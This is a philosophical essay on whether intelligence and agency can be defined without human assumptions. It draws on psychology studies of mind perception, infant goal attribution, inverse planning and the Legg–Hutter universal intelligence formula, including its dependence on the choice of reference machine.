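# Can intelligence and agency be defined without human assumptions?

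## What would a definition of intelligence free of human assumptions have to do?

People ascribe intelligence and agency to one another every day. Roughly, an intelligent being is good at getting what it is after, and an agent acts rather than merely being pushed about. Both ideas grew out of dealings between human beings. Researchers now apply them to octopuses, plants, ant colonies and computer programs, and speculate about life on other planets, without an agreed definition of either. Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* cites a survey that found hundreds of definitions of intelligence alone. Philosophers have not settled whether anyone can define the two properties without relying on the human case.

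*Escherichia coli*, a bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long, swims in short straight runs separated by tumbles that turn it in a random new direction. It tumbles less often while the concentration of a nutrient is rising, so on balance it moves towards food.

A planet like the Earth can be considered as an orbiting body or as a living system. Gravity and momentum determine its orbit. According to one hypothesis, its organisms, oceans, rock and air also work together to keep the climate within a range that life can survive. For instance, warmth speeds up the weathering of rock, which removes carbon dioxide from the air and cools the planet.

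An explosion begins with a spark in fuel. The burning region heats the fuel next to it until that ignites too, and this continues until no fuel remains, largely regardless of where the spark fell.

Most people would judge whether a bacterium, a regulated climate or an explosion is an agent, or is intelligent, before they had a reason for the judgement. *Intelligent systems in the context of surrounding environment* compares the behaviour of *E. coli* with the instinctive feeling that bacteria are not intelligent, and asks whether that feeling is mistaken. All three systems reach much the same outcome from many starting points, so the obvious criterion, a tendency towards a particular outcome, cannot by itself distinguish them.

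### Intelligence, agency and goals

Intelligence can be provisionally defined as how well a system reaches goals across varied conditions. This wording follows a well-known formula by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, Bruiger (2021) objects that their formula does not distinguish between the different things one might mean by goals, environments and agents. He is right, and the definition is only a starting point. A goal is an outcome towards which a system directs its behaviour, whether or not the system represents that outcome to itself.

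A system has agency if it acts towards goals of its own, rather than merely having things happen to it. Such a system is called an agent, however smart it is. *A Matter of Time* (2026) finds the word "agency" used variously for self-maintenance, adaptive control, goal-directedness, anticipation and autonomy, and *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) denies that there is a single correct notion. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues give a useful breakdown, adapted from earlier philosophical work. On their account, an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adjusts its actions according to them.

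A human heuristic is a quick, mostly unnoticed rule that people use to judge that something thinks or wants, shaped by long experience with other people. A property is observer-relative when a system has it only given some observer's interests, knowledge or way of describing things. A dandelion's being a weed is observer-relative, while its mass is not. Some writers think goals are observer-relative too. *Rich Sutton*, Matuschak's notes on an essay by that computer scientist, records the proposal that having a goal is a property of a system's interaction with an observer, and that one should credit a system with a goal when doing so helps one to understand its behaviour. Observer-relative properties are not necessarily human-centred, because the observer need not be human.

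Agency and intelligence can occur separately. Bruiger counts an organism as an agent because it acts on its own behalf, using its own energy to maintain itself, and a bacterium does that with a very small repertoire. Coelho Mollo (2022), in *Intelligent Behaviour*, allows that bacteria may have cognition in a broad sense but still lack intelligence, which he thinks requires behaviour that is, often enough, general, flexible, goal-directed and adaptive. A pocket calculator, by contrast, is competent but has no goals of its own. Palanca-Castan, Sánchez Tajadura and Cofré (2020), in *Towards an interdisciplinary framework about intelligence*, deny that it behaves purposefully, because it turns complex inputs into outputs but has no autonomy. Even a tool with much broader competence, such as a route planner that can handle any city and any road closure, has no goals of its own. Such a tool has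 what Bruiger calls derived intelligence, which belongs to the people who design or use it.

The separation can be disputed. Bruiger himself equates intelligence in biology with the ability to survive, which makes every living thing intelligent by definition. Abel and colleagues leave open whether either property requires the other.

Intelligence and agency are distinct from consciousness, the having of experiences. Bruiger points out that one can describe both in terms of behaviour. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, mention blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond to things they are not aware of seeing. Earlier work had discussed this as intelligent action without consciousness. Palanca-Castan and colleagues describe an older, strict philosophical sense of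 "intelligence", with roots in Plato and Aristotle, in which it means knowing with awareness and belongs fully to humans alone. Under that definition, a bacterium could not be fully intelligent, whatever it did.

### Too narrow, too broad, or made to fit

The strict sense starts from human abilities. So does the psychologist Edwin Boring's view that intelligence is what intelligence tests test. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) credits this view with being easy to apply and with tracking such things as academic achievement, but rejects it as a universal definition because its problems become especially clear with non-human subjects. Part of the problem, according to Coelho Mollo, is that the tests often rely on language and mathematics, and so exclude any creature that does not use external symbols.

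Replacing the test with a wider set of "intellectual tasks" does little to remove human assumptions. According to *On Defining the Intelligence of Behaviour and Machines*, the criteria for choosing such tasks are either subjective in a human-centred way or already depend on the notion of intelligence. Measures of success in nature have a similar problem. People who ask which species has done best tend to point to technology, culture and the power to reshape surroundings. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) objects that these are the typical products of general intelligence, chosen by judges who have it. It also argues that general intelligence is wasteful in a stable and predictable environment. A bacterium that thrives in such an environment scores badly on a scale that has little to do with how it lives. This is an example of over-exclusion, in which a definition shuts out unfamiliar minds.

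The natural remedy is to define intelligence by something more general, such as goal-directed behaviour, but this may include everything. Guided missiles would qualify, and perhaps rivers, which flow round most obstacles to reach the sea. Abel and colleagues observe that one can credit even a rock with a goal, such as rolling down a hill or convincing all observers that it is a rock. They support this with a result from inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer a system's goals from its behaviour. If a system values every outcome at zero, no action is better than any other, so whatever it does is optimal. Because this empty goal fits all possible behaviour, behaviour alone never determines a single goal.

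Some authors accept the consequence. *Toward the Axiomatization of Intelligence* (2025) starts from a definition so broad that a pile of sand qualifies, and defends it as a foundation for describing practically useful kinds of intelligence. This over-inclusion may be harmless in a starting point for mathematics. But a definition that counts everything as intelligent can't help anyone who wants to know whether an explosion differs in kind from a bacterium.

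A careful author can avoid both failures with a definition that includes people and crows and excludes stones and thermostats. But the author may have drawn the line to match judgments they had already made. For example, Kagan and colleagues note that some accounts would count a sufficiently complex thermostat as an agent, and reply that most people, intuitively, would not want to draw that conclusion. They propose, as a necessary condition for agency, that a system must transform the information it receives and that its own activity must change how it does so. A thermostat fails this condition because it reacts by fixed rules.

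The condition has merits, since it mentions no species and one can measure whether a system meets it. But the judgment that a thermostat is not an agent came before the condition, and part of the case for the condition is that it agrees with that judgment. The class a thermostat belongs to also seems to depend on how one describes it. Kagan and colleagues place the classical on/off thermostat among systems with no memory, and the "bang-bang" thermostat, which also switches fully on or fully off, among systems with internal states. Neither counts as an agent, so the conclusion is the same under both descriptions.

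Coelho Mollo thinks that intuitions carry very little weight, if any, and that a notion of intelligence must be justified by its usefulness to the sciences that use it. Wang wants a definition to stay closer to ordinary usage. He borrows four requirements from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap (similarity to the everyday concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity) and concludes that a definition that did not apply to an average human being would be about something else. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Coelho Mollo also wants a definition to respond to the way scientists already use the word. Both allow a definition to overrule common opinion about bacteria, but they leave little room for one on which people are not intelligent.

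### Four conditions

*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) asks for a definition that applies beyond humans, respects physical limits such as finite time and energy, doesn't count merely producing order as intelligence, and can be measured and disconfirmed. The requirement about physical limits doesn't help distinguish a bacterium, a planet and an explosion, because all three are physical systems with finite energy. A requirement for stability matters more in these cases. That gives the following list.

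- The definition names no human trait.
- It excludes something.
- Someone can check whether a given system meets it.
- Its verdicts do not flip with arbitrary choices.

Coelho Mollo defends the ban on human traits, which he calls species-neutrality, for reasons as much practical as philosophical. If humans are the standard, researchers may fail to study forms of intelligence that come from very different bodies and needs, or may study them only by comparison with an irrelevant benchmark. But the ban also makes it harder for a definition to exclude things like stones, because each human trait removed is one less criterion for excluding them. Wang warns that the broadest possible concept is empty.

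To make a definition of intelligence checkable, Wang advises against relying on other vague, undefined words, such as "mind" or "thinking". A formula is not enough either, because people must still interpret it when they apply it to the world. He gives the example of probability, which has exact axioms, though people still disagree about how to apply them.

Stability is the hardest of the four requirements to meet. Abel and colleagues argue that every part of their account of agency depends on a reference frame, meaning the boundary, variables and goals an observer chooses before asking whether something is an agent. For example, a bacterium that tumbles less when food increases is adaptive if any change of output in response to input counts as adaptation. If only a change in the rule itself counts, the same bacterium is not adaptive, because it always follows one rule. Kagan and colleagues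 object that this view makes agency belong to a perspective rather than to the system, so it cannot be an objective feature of the system. They describe the drawback fairly, but it does not show that the view is false.

A definition can depend on a frame of reference and still be acceptable. A train's velocity depends on one, and physicists can work with this because they have exact rules for converting between frames. Abel and colleagues offer no such rules for agency. They say that they have no formal proof of their claim and that it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. The condition should therefore allow a choice if the verdict is the same under all reasonable choices, or if there is a reason, other than the verdict, for preferring that one.

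### Where a human element can enter

A concept that began in human experience can later be defined without reference to it. Temperature began as what feels hot or cold to the skin, but its modern definition relates a body's energy to its entropy. Critics often call a definition of intelligence human-centred because of where the concept came from. "Intelligence" did begin as a word for comparing people with one another, and Bruiger describes it as an abstraction from human experience, always "measured by someone with a particular yardstick for particular purposes". But this origin does little to show that a particular definition is human-centred.

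Human assumptions can also enter a definition through the cases used to test it. Wolfram (2018), in *Stephen Wolfram Q&A*, compares intelligence to life, which is easy to recognise on Earth by looking for RNA and cell membranes but very hard to define in the abstract. All known examples of life share one history, so nobody can tell from them which features are essential. The sample is worse for intelligence, because humans are both the judges and the leading example. Test cases can make a definition human-centred if an author keeps adding clauses until it gives the familiar verdict on every case. One safeguard is to try the finished definition on things that weren't used to develop it, such as planets and explosions, which hardly anyone has in mind when defining intelligence.

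A definition's content makes it human-centred if applying it requires a human trait or a human judgement. Traits such as language are easy to spot, but judgements are harder. Coelho Mollo's characterisation mentions no species, yet it calls for behaviour that is "appropriate" in light of goals that the system "plausibly" has, and somebody must decide what is plausible. Most observers will agree about a crow, but for a planet they have little to go on except human heuristics. Coelho Mollo accepts that his terms are fuzzy and wants researchers to settle borderline cases by asking where it is useful to speak of intelligence. That is a sensible policy for a science, but it makes a human choice part of the definition's content.

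### Does it help to drop the word?

Some writers would rather avoid the term "intelligence". *playing taboo with intelligence* borrows a rule from a party game in which players must describe a thing without using the obvious words. It recommends that two people who mean different things by "intelligence" each say what they mean, such as "problem-solving ability", and argue about facts. Coelho Mollo is tempted to drop the notion because, after a century of research, researchers still struggle to say what they are studying. He keeps it because he thinks it picks out something narrower than cognition and different from rationality.

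Palanca-Castan and colleagues propose "purposeful behaviour" as a replacement. A system shows it when it gathers information from its surroundings, processes that information, and modifies its actions to fulfil explicit or implicit goals. They compare systems on three scales: access to information, information processing, and "behavioural space", the range of things a system can do. A purposeful system needs at least a little of each, so a library, which has only information, and a multi-tool, which has only a range of uses, don't qualify. A thermostat barely qualifies, with one temperature reading, one comparison and one switch.

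With the change of word, people no longer rank at the top of every scale by default. A crab will probably never beat a person at Go, but Palanca-Castan and colleagues give it a far larger behavioural space than AlphaGo, the program that plays Go at championship level, because the crab could push stones around a board and can also dig, moult and catch prey.

But the scales measure how much of each capacity a system has, and we still need the word "goal" to decide whether its behaviour is purposeful. *My Naturalistic Awakening* calls a goal a "mentalistic object" and remarks that a human who imagines one imagines an agent full of wanting. Wolfram (2016), in *AI & The Future Of Civilization*, traces our notions of purpose to the particulars of our biology, psychology and cultural history. If both are right, we now have the same difficulty defining "purpose" without human assumptions that we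 had with "intelligence". This is easy to miss with a thermostat, because we can say it aims at twenty degrees on the grounds that a person set the dial. Nobody set a goal for the bacterium, so if reaching food is its goal, and burning all the fuel is not the goal of an explosion, there must be some other reason for the difference.

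## How do people decide that something has a mind or a goal?

People who think a bacterium has a goal usually base this on how it moves. Movement can make people see goals even in things that obviously have none, such as pieces of cardboard.

Heider and Simmel made a film of about two and a half minutes for *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944). In it, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They showed the film to 34 undergraduate women and asked them only to write down what happened. One woman described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she once called the large triangle "he". The other 33 described the shapes as living things, mostly people but birds in two cases, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical story, two men fight over a girl, who hides in a room and then escapes with one of them.

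Heider and Simmel told a second group, of 36, to interpret the movements as the actions of persons. All but one described the large triangle with words such as "aggressive", "mean" or "bully", and half said that two men were fighting over a woman. This shows how closely people agree about a character once they have been told that there is one. A third group, of 44, saw the film in reverse. All but two still saw human actions, although they were asked what kind of person each shape was, which encouraged this. Their stories varied much more, and one involved Man, Woman, Evil and Fate, so people can agree that something is acting on purpose without agreeing on what the purpose is.

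The film was hardly neutral, since its makers had planned a fight and a chase. They explained that they used words like "fight" in their own list of scenes because a purely geometrical description would be too complicated to understand. According to *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes*, many later researchers reused this film, so the result may also depend on its peculiarities. Studies of infants provide evidence from quite different animations.

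### Needless detours

Infants can't say what they see, so psychologists measure how long they look. Infants tend to look longer at events they find unexpected or hard to process. *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues) used this method to test whether infants attribute goals to moving shapes. *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) reviews that experiment and several later ones Csibra worked on.

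Infants repeatedly watched a ball jump over an obstacle to reach another ball. The researchers then removed the obstacle and showed the ball making the same jump in one event and going straight to the other ball in another. At nine and twelve months, infants looked longer at the familiar jump, as if they had expected the ball to take the shortest available route. If they had remembered only the movement, the straight path should have surprised them more.

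To check whether infants might simply find straight paths less interesting, the researchers showed other infants a ball that jumped from the beginning even though the obstacle stood behind it. These infants did not look longer at the jump when the obstacle was gone, so an unnecessary jump surprised infants only if the earlier jumps had been necessary.

Infants can even infer a goal that they never see achieved. In another animation, a big ball follows a small one towards a narrow gap, goes round the barriers because it doesn't fit, and continues the chase. When the researchers widened the gap, twelve-month-olds looked longer if the big ball still went the long way round.

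Csibra concludes that infants treat an outcome as a goal when the behaviour is an efficient way of reaching it in the circumstances. He calls this the teleological stance, and thinks it requires no idea of beliefs or desires. He also doubts that people learn it by watching other people and then extend it to shapes. If he is right, this rule is less human-centred in origin than the other human heuristics. The experiments with balls can't settle this, because nine-month-olds have already spent months among people. But the review *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* describes a study that fits his view, in which infants of six to eight months apparently cared more about efficiency than about what human bodies do. They looked longer at a reach that needlessly moved objects out of the way than at an arm that snaked round an obstacle in a way no human arm can.

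### From a path to a goal

The cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum turned this idea into a mathematical model called inverse planning. Planning starts with a goal and works out a good path to it. An observer who sees the path can reason in the other direction, by asking which goal would make that path a sensible one. The model uses Bayes' rule:

P(goal | path, surroundings) ∝ P(path | goal, surroundings) × P(goal)

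The last term is how likely the observer thought the goal was before seeing anything move. The term before it is how likely the path would be given that goal, which is higher for efficient paths. The model allows for some mistakes, so a wasteful path is unlikely but still possible.

Suppose a dot starts in the bottom left corner of a room divided into squares, with a star four squares to its right and a moon four squares above it. The dot can move up, down, left or right, and the observer initially thinks the star and the moon are equally likely to be its goal. Suppose also that each wasted step makes a path half as likely.

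The dot moves up two squares. If its goal is the moon, it has wasted no steps. If its goal is the star, it now needs six more steps, for a total of eight instead of four. Those four wasted steps make the path sixteen times less likely, so the observer should be about 94% confident that the goal is the moon.

If a wall two squares high stands immediately to the right of the starting square, the shortest route to the star now begins with the same two steps up. Those steps are no longer evidence for either goal, so the observer should stay at 50%. If the dot then turns right over the top of the wall, it has wasted two steps if it is heading for the moon and none if it is heading for the star. The star becomes four times as likely as the moon, which gives it a probability of 80%.

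Inverse planning explains why infants cared about the obstacle, because the same movement can be good evidence for a goal in one setting and no evidence in another. The model is also precise enough that later researchers have used it to build a statistical test for agents.

However, the calculation depends on the observer's assumptions. Even if the dot were drifting without a goal, the observer would divide all the probability between the star and the moon, because those were the only options. The observer must also decide what counts as waste. A bacterium that turns in random directions on its way to food seems to waste a lot of effort, but it looks more efficient to an observer who knows that it can't choose which direction it turns.

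### What people think minds are like

Seeing a goal in a moving dot is different from thinking that the dot has a mind. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, studied judgements about minds with an online survey. Respondents compared pairs of characters from a set of 13, which included a baby, an adult woman, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dog, a frog, a robot, a dead woman and God. They rated, for instance, whether a five-year-old girl or a chimpanzee was more capable of feeling pain. Each survey covered one of 18 mental capacities or one of six personal judgements, and 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys.

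The researchers then found that two dimensions could explain most of the differences in the ratings. The first, which they called experience, covered capacities such as hunger, fear, pain and joy, and accounted for 88% of the variance. The second, which they called agency, covered self-control, morality, memory, planning and thought, and accounted for 8%. God scored high on agency and low on experience. Agency in this sense requires much more than acting towards one's own goals, which a bacterium could do without any sense of morality.

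The two dimensions were related to different moral judgements. Respondents thought characters high in agency deserved more punishment for causing a death and found it more painful to harm characters high in experience. So when people judge whether something has a mind, they may partly be judging how to treat it.

Later studies disagree about the number of dimensions. Bownds (2017) quotes a paper whose four studies consistently found three, which the researchers call body, heart and mind. They think experience and agency may describe how people distinguish one being from another, rather than how people understand mental life. *Expanding the Mind Club* reports three studies, with 270 people in total, that used a broader sample of 40 entities. A single dimension explained 82–84% of the variance. This differs less from the 2007 result than it seems to, because the first dimension in that survey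 also explained most of the variance.

The results probably depend a good deal on the choice of characters. Seven of the 13 in the 2007 survey were living humans at various stages of life or in various conditions, and none was a plant, a microbe or a planet. The respondents were also mostly white and Christian. The survey is good evidence that people judge minds on more than one dimension, but it can't show how many kinds of mind there are.

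### Speed

People also seem to attribute more mind to things that move at about their own pace. In *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind*, Morewedge, Preston and Wegner asked 240 people to rate 22 things, from rocks and sloths to hummingbirds, for speed and for how much they appeared to have a mind. Things that seemed to move at close to human speed got the highest ratings for mind. Familiar mammals move at about our pace, which might have explained this result, but the researchers found the same pattern when they showed people films of robots and animated figures slowed down, at a human pace and sped up.

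In one experiment, 94 students watched a cartoon of a purple blob that oozes down a street and eats a stop sign, a car and a bicycle. The blob moved identically in every version, and only the speed of the people in the background differed. Students attributed slightly more mind to the blob when it moved at the same speed as those people.

*Timescale Halo* (Hernandez, Preston and Hepler, 2014) suggests that liking may explain why people who move at a normal speed seem to have more of a mind. Students watched films of people walking at different speeds and rated them on both pleasant and unpleasant mental traits. If walking at a normal speed makes someone seem to have more of a mind, it should raise ratings for scheming as well as for cleverness. In the pilot study, with 51 students, average walkers scored higher than slow or fast ones on positive traits but lower on negative ones. A larger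 study found the same pattern, and overall liking for the walker accounted for it. Both studies used only human walkers, so they don't show whether liking also explains the results for robots and the blob.

Either explanation gives us reason to distrust our intuitions about unfamiliar systems. Morewedge and colleagues suggest that a plant growing towards the light might seem to want sunlight if we saw it in a time-lapse film. Rock weathers far more slowly than a plant grows, and an explosion is over almost at once. Our feeling that neither has a mind may be correct, but their speed would probably give us that feeling even if it were wrong.

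A different bias can make people see purpose in nature too readily. *Anthropocentric Biases in Teleological Thinking* (Preston and Shin, 2021) reports five studies with 1,788 people. Participants agreed more that trees produce oxygen so that humans can breathe than that trees produce it so that leopards can breathe. The same bias may influence people who find it natural that the Earth keeps its climate suitable for life, since that climate suits humans.

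### Is intelligence only a label?

In their *Aeon* essay *What is intelligent life?*, the archaeologists Abigail Desmond and Michael Haslam argue that intelligence is itself a human heuristic. Our ancestors acquired toolmaking, speech, planning and the use of symbols at different times over millions of years, and these abilities now occur together almost exclusively in modern humans. Among people, one ability is therefore a good sign of the others, so someone who speaks in complex sentences can very likely also plan a meal. In their view, "intelligence" is our label for the whole collection of abilities that meant success in our lineage.

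Early humans also benefited from noticing these abilities in others. Someone who watched a neighbour survive a leopard could copy the solution, whether it was a pointed stick, a pit or a warning shouted from a tree. Desmond and Haslam think evolution therefore gave us a kind of alarm that goes off when someone solves a problem in a way we did not expect.

We also react to signs of intelligence in other species. California ground squirrels chew shed rattlesnake skin and rub it on themselves, which disguises their scent, and we call this clever, but we don't say the same of a squirrel that freezes in front of a car. Desmond and Haslam regard both as inflexible behaviour that usually keeps squirrels alive, so the difference is in our reaction.

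Surprise then fades as we learn how the behavior is produced. Once we know that ants are following fixed responses to pheromones, their tactics no longer seem intelligent. Similarly, few people regard chess as a mark of true intelligence now that computers beat grandmasters. The computer scientist Larry Tesler explained this by saying that "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." Since the ants and the chess programs have not changed, Desmond and Haslam conclude that the intelligence was never in them, and that people who call something intelligent are describing their own expectations.

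They compare intelligence to a rainbow. A rainbow is real, but only for someone at the right angle to the sun and water droplets. Its colour bands depend on human eyes and on where a culture divides blue from green. In the same way, intelligence is real to us but not one thing in nature. They conclude that the search for artificial general intelligence, a machine with intelligence as broad as a person's, "misses the point", because nobody can automate a human way of seeing that keeps changing.

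The claim about surprise is partly right. *Causes and consequences of mind perception* (2010) gives the example of a car, which seems mindless while it responds predictably but seems to have a mind of its own when it starts to lurch and stall. But we also expect a grandmaster to beat a beginner, and we think no less of the grandmaster's intelligence when it happens, so surprise can't be the full explanation. Desmond and Haslam could reply that we make an exception for humans, and perhaps we do. But they also fail to distinguish predicting that a player will win from knowing how the player will do it. Knowing how ants and computers get their results seems to do more to make them look mechanical than being able to predict those results.

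Desmond and Haslam's own examples suggest that an ability remains after observers stop being surprised by it. Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* can plan a roundabout route to their prey and follow it after losing sight of the prey. Desmond and Haslam rightly say that our discovery of this changed nothing about what the spiders had been doing, so the spiders had the ability before anyone was surprised by it. One could measure it by varying the length of the route and counting how often the spiders reach their prey.

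The rainbow doesn't quite support their conclusion either. A rainbow's position depends on where the observer is, but a camera in the same place will record one too. Only the division into named colours depends on the observer being human. Intelligence might likewise depend on a point of view without depending on a human one.

### The comparison with heat

Intelligence could still turn out to be like temperature, which people first knew through touch but can now define without it. Touch is an unreliable guide to temperature. A metal railing feels colder than a wooden bench at the same temperature because it draws heat from the hand faster. Lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to one that has been in cold. The feeling of heat does depend on the person touching, so someone living before thermometers could have concluded, in the style of Desmond and Haslam,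 that "hot" describes only that person's state. They would have been wrong, because objects also have a temperature that can be measured without touch.

But making heat independent of touch took more than a definition. Thermometers that used the expansion of mercury, alcohol or air gave nearly the same readings. Where the readings differed, physicists could investigate why and correct for it, and they eventually defined a temperature scale that does not depend on any particular substance. They could also use the instruments to correct judgments made by touch and to help explain why those judgments were wrong, as with the railing.

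Intelligence would have to pass the same kind of test. Measures built on different principles would need to rank systems in much the same order, including systems that the measures' designers had never considered. They would also need to explain why we overrate some animals and underrate others. Formulas for a general measure have been proposed, but each is only a candidate until other measures agree with it.

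Among people, different measures of intelligence agree to some extent, since those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Desmond and Haslam's account predicts that this agreement should break down outside our species, because only in humans do the abilities occur together. They warn that a sea otter's use of tools doesn't show that it can count or plan ahead. Similarly, a Go program ranks above a crab in skill at Go but below it in the range of things each can do. If this pattern is general, no single number will do for intelligence what temperature does for heat.

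Even if only humans would group certain abilities under the name "intelligence", there could still be something to measure. The everyday idea of heat turned out to cover two quantities, temperature and the amount of heat. A warm bath has a lower temperature than a cup of boiling water, but it can melt far more ice. "Intelligence" may likewise have to be divided into abilities such as planning, learning and using tools, each with its own measure. Building a machine with all of them would then be a definite aim.

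## Can intelligence be defined as success at reaching goals?

If abilities such as planning, learning and using tools occur together only in humans, a general definition of intelligence might do better to measure what those abilities achieve rather than the abilities themselves. Legg and Hutter took this approach in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They compared expert definitions of human intelligence and found a common core, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned that phrase into a formula for scoring any system that takes in signals and acts on them.

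### How the formula works

An agent and an environment take turns. On each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, someone keeps tossing two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up. The observation is how the coins landed, and the reward is one dollar for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one.

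A policy is a rule that determines how the agent acts after any history of observations, rewards and actions. One policy for the coin game is always to guess one head, which is the best choice if the coins are fair. Another is to keep count of the results and change the guess if the coins seem biased. Nothing about the agent except its policy enters the formula, so it makes no difference whether a brain or a computer carries the policy out.

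The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible. This goal can cover many different tasks, because an environment can give reward for anything from winning a game to solving a puzzle. Legg and Hutter compare it to training an animal with treats, where the animal may only want the treats but will learn whatever trick earns them.

An agent might do well in one environment through luck or specialisation, so the formula adds up its results in every environment that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many of these, and they can't all count equally, so Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, or K, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short program can print zeros in a loop. A random string of the same length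 almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of K halves an environment's weight:

score of a policy = Σ 2^(−K(m)) × V(m)

The sum runs over all computable environments m, and V(m) is the policy's expected total reward in m, which is at most 1.

The preference for simple environments reflects the way intelligent people reason. They continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those numbers and gives 58 next. Sometimes the simple guess turns out badly. Suppose a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn, and you get the note whenever you say yes. By the thirteenth note, yes is the intelligent answer, even if the stranger secretly plans to shoot anyone who gives it. Legg and Hutter therefore want to reward actions that are likely to succeed given what the agent knows, and summing performance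 over many environments rewards such actions on average.

Deep Blue, IBM's championship-level chess computer, would score very low because it can only play chess. A crude program that usually repeats whatever has worked before would score higher. Legg and Hutter wonder whether humans would score so highly compared with some learning programs, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from human senses.

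The formula mentions no species, language, body or list of tasks, and Legg and Hutter call it "in no way anthropocentric". Its most obvious drawback is that no computer can calculate K in general, so any actual test could only approximate the score. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not also be a test. For instance, mathematicians have an exact definition of a random sequence, although no finite set of tests can prove that a sequence is random. This is a good reply, but the formula has other problems.

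### The reference machine

K depends on which computer runs the programs, known as the reference machine. A pattern that takes one command on one machine may take a page of instructions on another. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, so changing the machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits. That difference hardly matters for a long string, but the formula uses K as an exponent, so a ten-bit difference changes an environment's weight about a thousandfold.

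Suppose there are only two environments, each lasting 100 turns. Environment 1 gives a reward of 1/100 every time the agent chooses action 0, and environment 2 gives the same reward for action 1. On machine A, environment 1 has a complexity of one bit and environment 2 has a complexity of three bits, so their weights are 1/2 and 1/8. Machine B swaps the complexities.

| Policy | Score on machine A | Score on machine B |
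|---|---|---|
| Always choose 0 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Always choose 1 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Start with 0, and switch if it earns nothing | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Always choosing 0 is four times as intelligent as always choosing 1 on machine A, but only a quarter as intelligent on machine B. Legg and Hutter concede that rankings can change with the machine, but they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines are simple. The example gives some reason to hope they are right, because the policy that learns loses at most one turn by guessing wrong and so does best on both machines.

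*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that this hope fails if any reference machine is allowed. Learning works in the example because a wrong guess loses little reward, but in some environments a single wrong action ends all future reward. Leike and Hutter take any policy that a computer could follow and construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy, but gives no reward once the agent does anything else. They then choose a reference machine on which this environment has such a short program that it outweighs the others. The chosen policy gets almost the highest possible score, even if that policy is to do nothing.

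The reverse can happen to AIXI, a theoretical agent that by definition gets the highest score on a given reference machine. On a different machine, it can score close to 0 while other agents score close to 1. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped create, is "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural choices, but they know of no satisfactory account of what makes a machine natural. They describe an earlier attempt based on how easily machines simulate one another, which failed because the calculation has no stable solution. Another idea is to allow only machines that are easy to simulate on some standard machine, but then someone must choose the standard.

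The formula therefore fails the condition that verdicts should not flip with arbitrary choices, at least until someone finds a good reason to rule out the strange machines. This fault is different from being human-centred, because mathematicians of another species would face the same choice and could make it just as arbitrarily. In practice, though, people would probably prefer a machine on which familiar environments count as simple.

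### Whose goals?

Because the environment supplies the reward, Legg and Hutter don't have to ask what goals an agent has. This makes the formula easy to apply to a computer program but odd for a bacterium. Most of the environments in the sum reward things that are irrelevant to a bacterium's life, and *E. coli* may be unable to detect those rewards. Its low score would show that it can't learn arbitrary games, but would show little about how well it reaches its own goals.

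If we instead counted only environments that reward reaching food, *E. coli* would do well in many of them. But the same swimming would score badly if the reward were for getting away from food. The formula doesn't determine which reward is right for a bacterium, so we would need to identify its goal first, perhaps from its behaviour.

Legg and Hutter acknowledge that reward is, strictly speaking, "an interpretation of the state of the environment", and that a more accurate model would have a separate part to interpret that state and assign rewards. They include that part in the environment for convenience. Elsewhere they remark that if survival or number of offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

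An advantage of the wide range of rewards is that we can use the formula to distinguish an explosion from a flexible learner without mentioning either in the formula. If we rewarded an explosion for every litre of fuel it burned, it would do very well in any room full of fuel. But it would burn the same way if burning earned nothing, so it would do badly over the full range of environments. The formula is less useful for distinguishing an explosion from a bacterium, since the bacterium also follows a fixed rule.

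*Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) objects that the formula also assumes a clear line between agent and environment. That line is easy to draw for a chess computer. On a planet, the agent could be the organisms alone, with the rock and air as their environment, or it could be the organisms, rock and air together, with sunlight and the rest of space as the environment. These two agents receive different signals and perform different actions, so they could have very different scores.

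The line between agent and environment also affects whether the score is meaningful. Legg and Hutter point out that an agent with complete control over its rewards could give itself the maximum all the time, much as a person might by taking drugs. This is a reason to place reward outside the agent, even though pain and pleasure arise inside a person, which suggests the opposite. Causal definitions of agency require a similar choice of boundary.

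*Open Ended Intelligence* proposes that intelligence is instead the process through which agents, boundaries and goals come to exist. That would avoid assuming any of them. However, the paper accepts that such a concept "can never be spoken of clearly", so it is hard to see how anyone could check whether a planet has it.

### A human standard on purpose

Another response is to choose openly how much each goal and environment should count. *What is Intelligence?*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from Legg and Hutter's definition and suggests giving more weight to the goals and environments that matter to us. Doing science would count for more than painting abstract art, and success in our solar system for more than success inside a black hole. The post also divides an agent's success by the resources it uses. Legg and Hutter reject that change, because a rat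 that could solve problems as well as a human would not be more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

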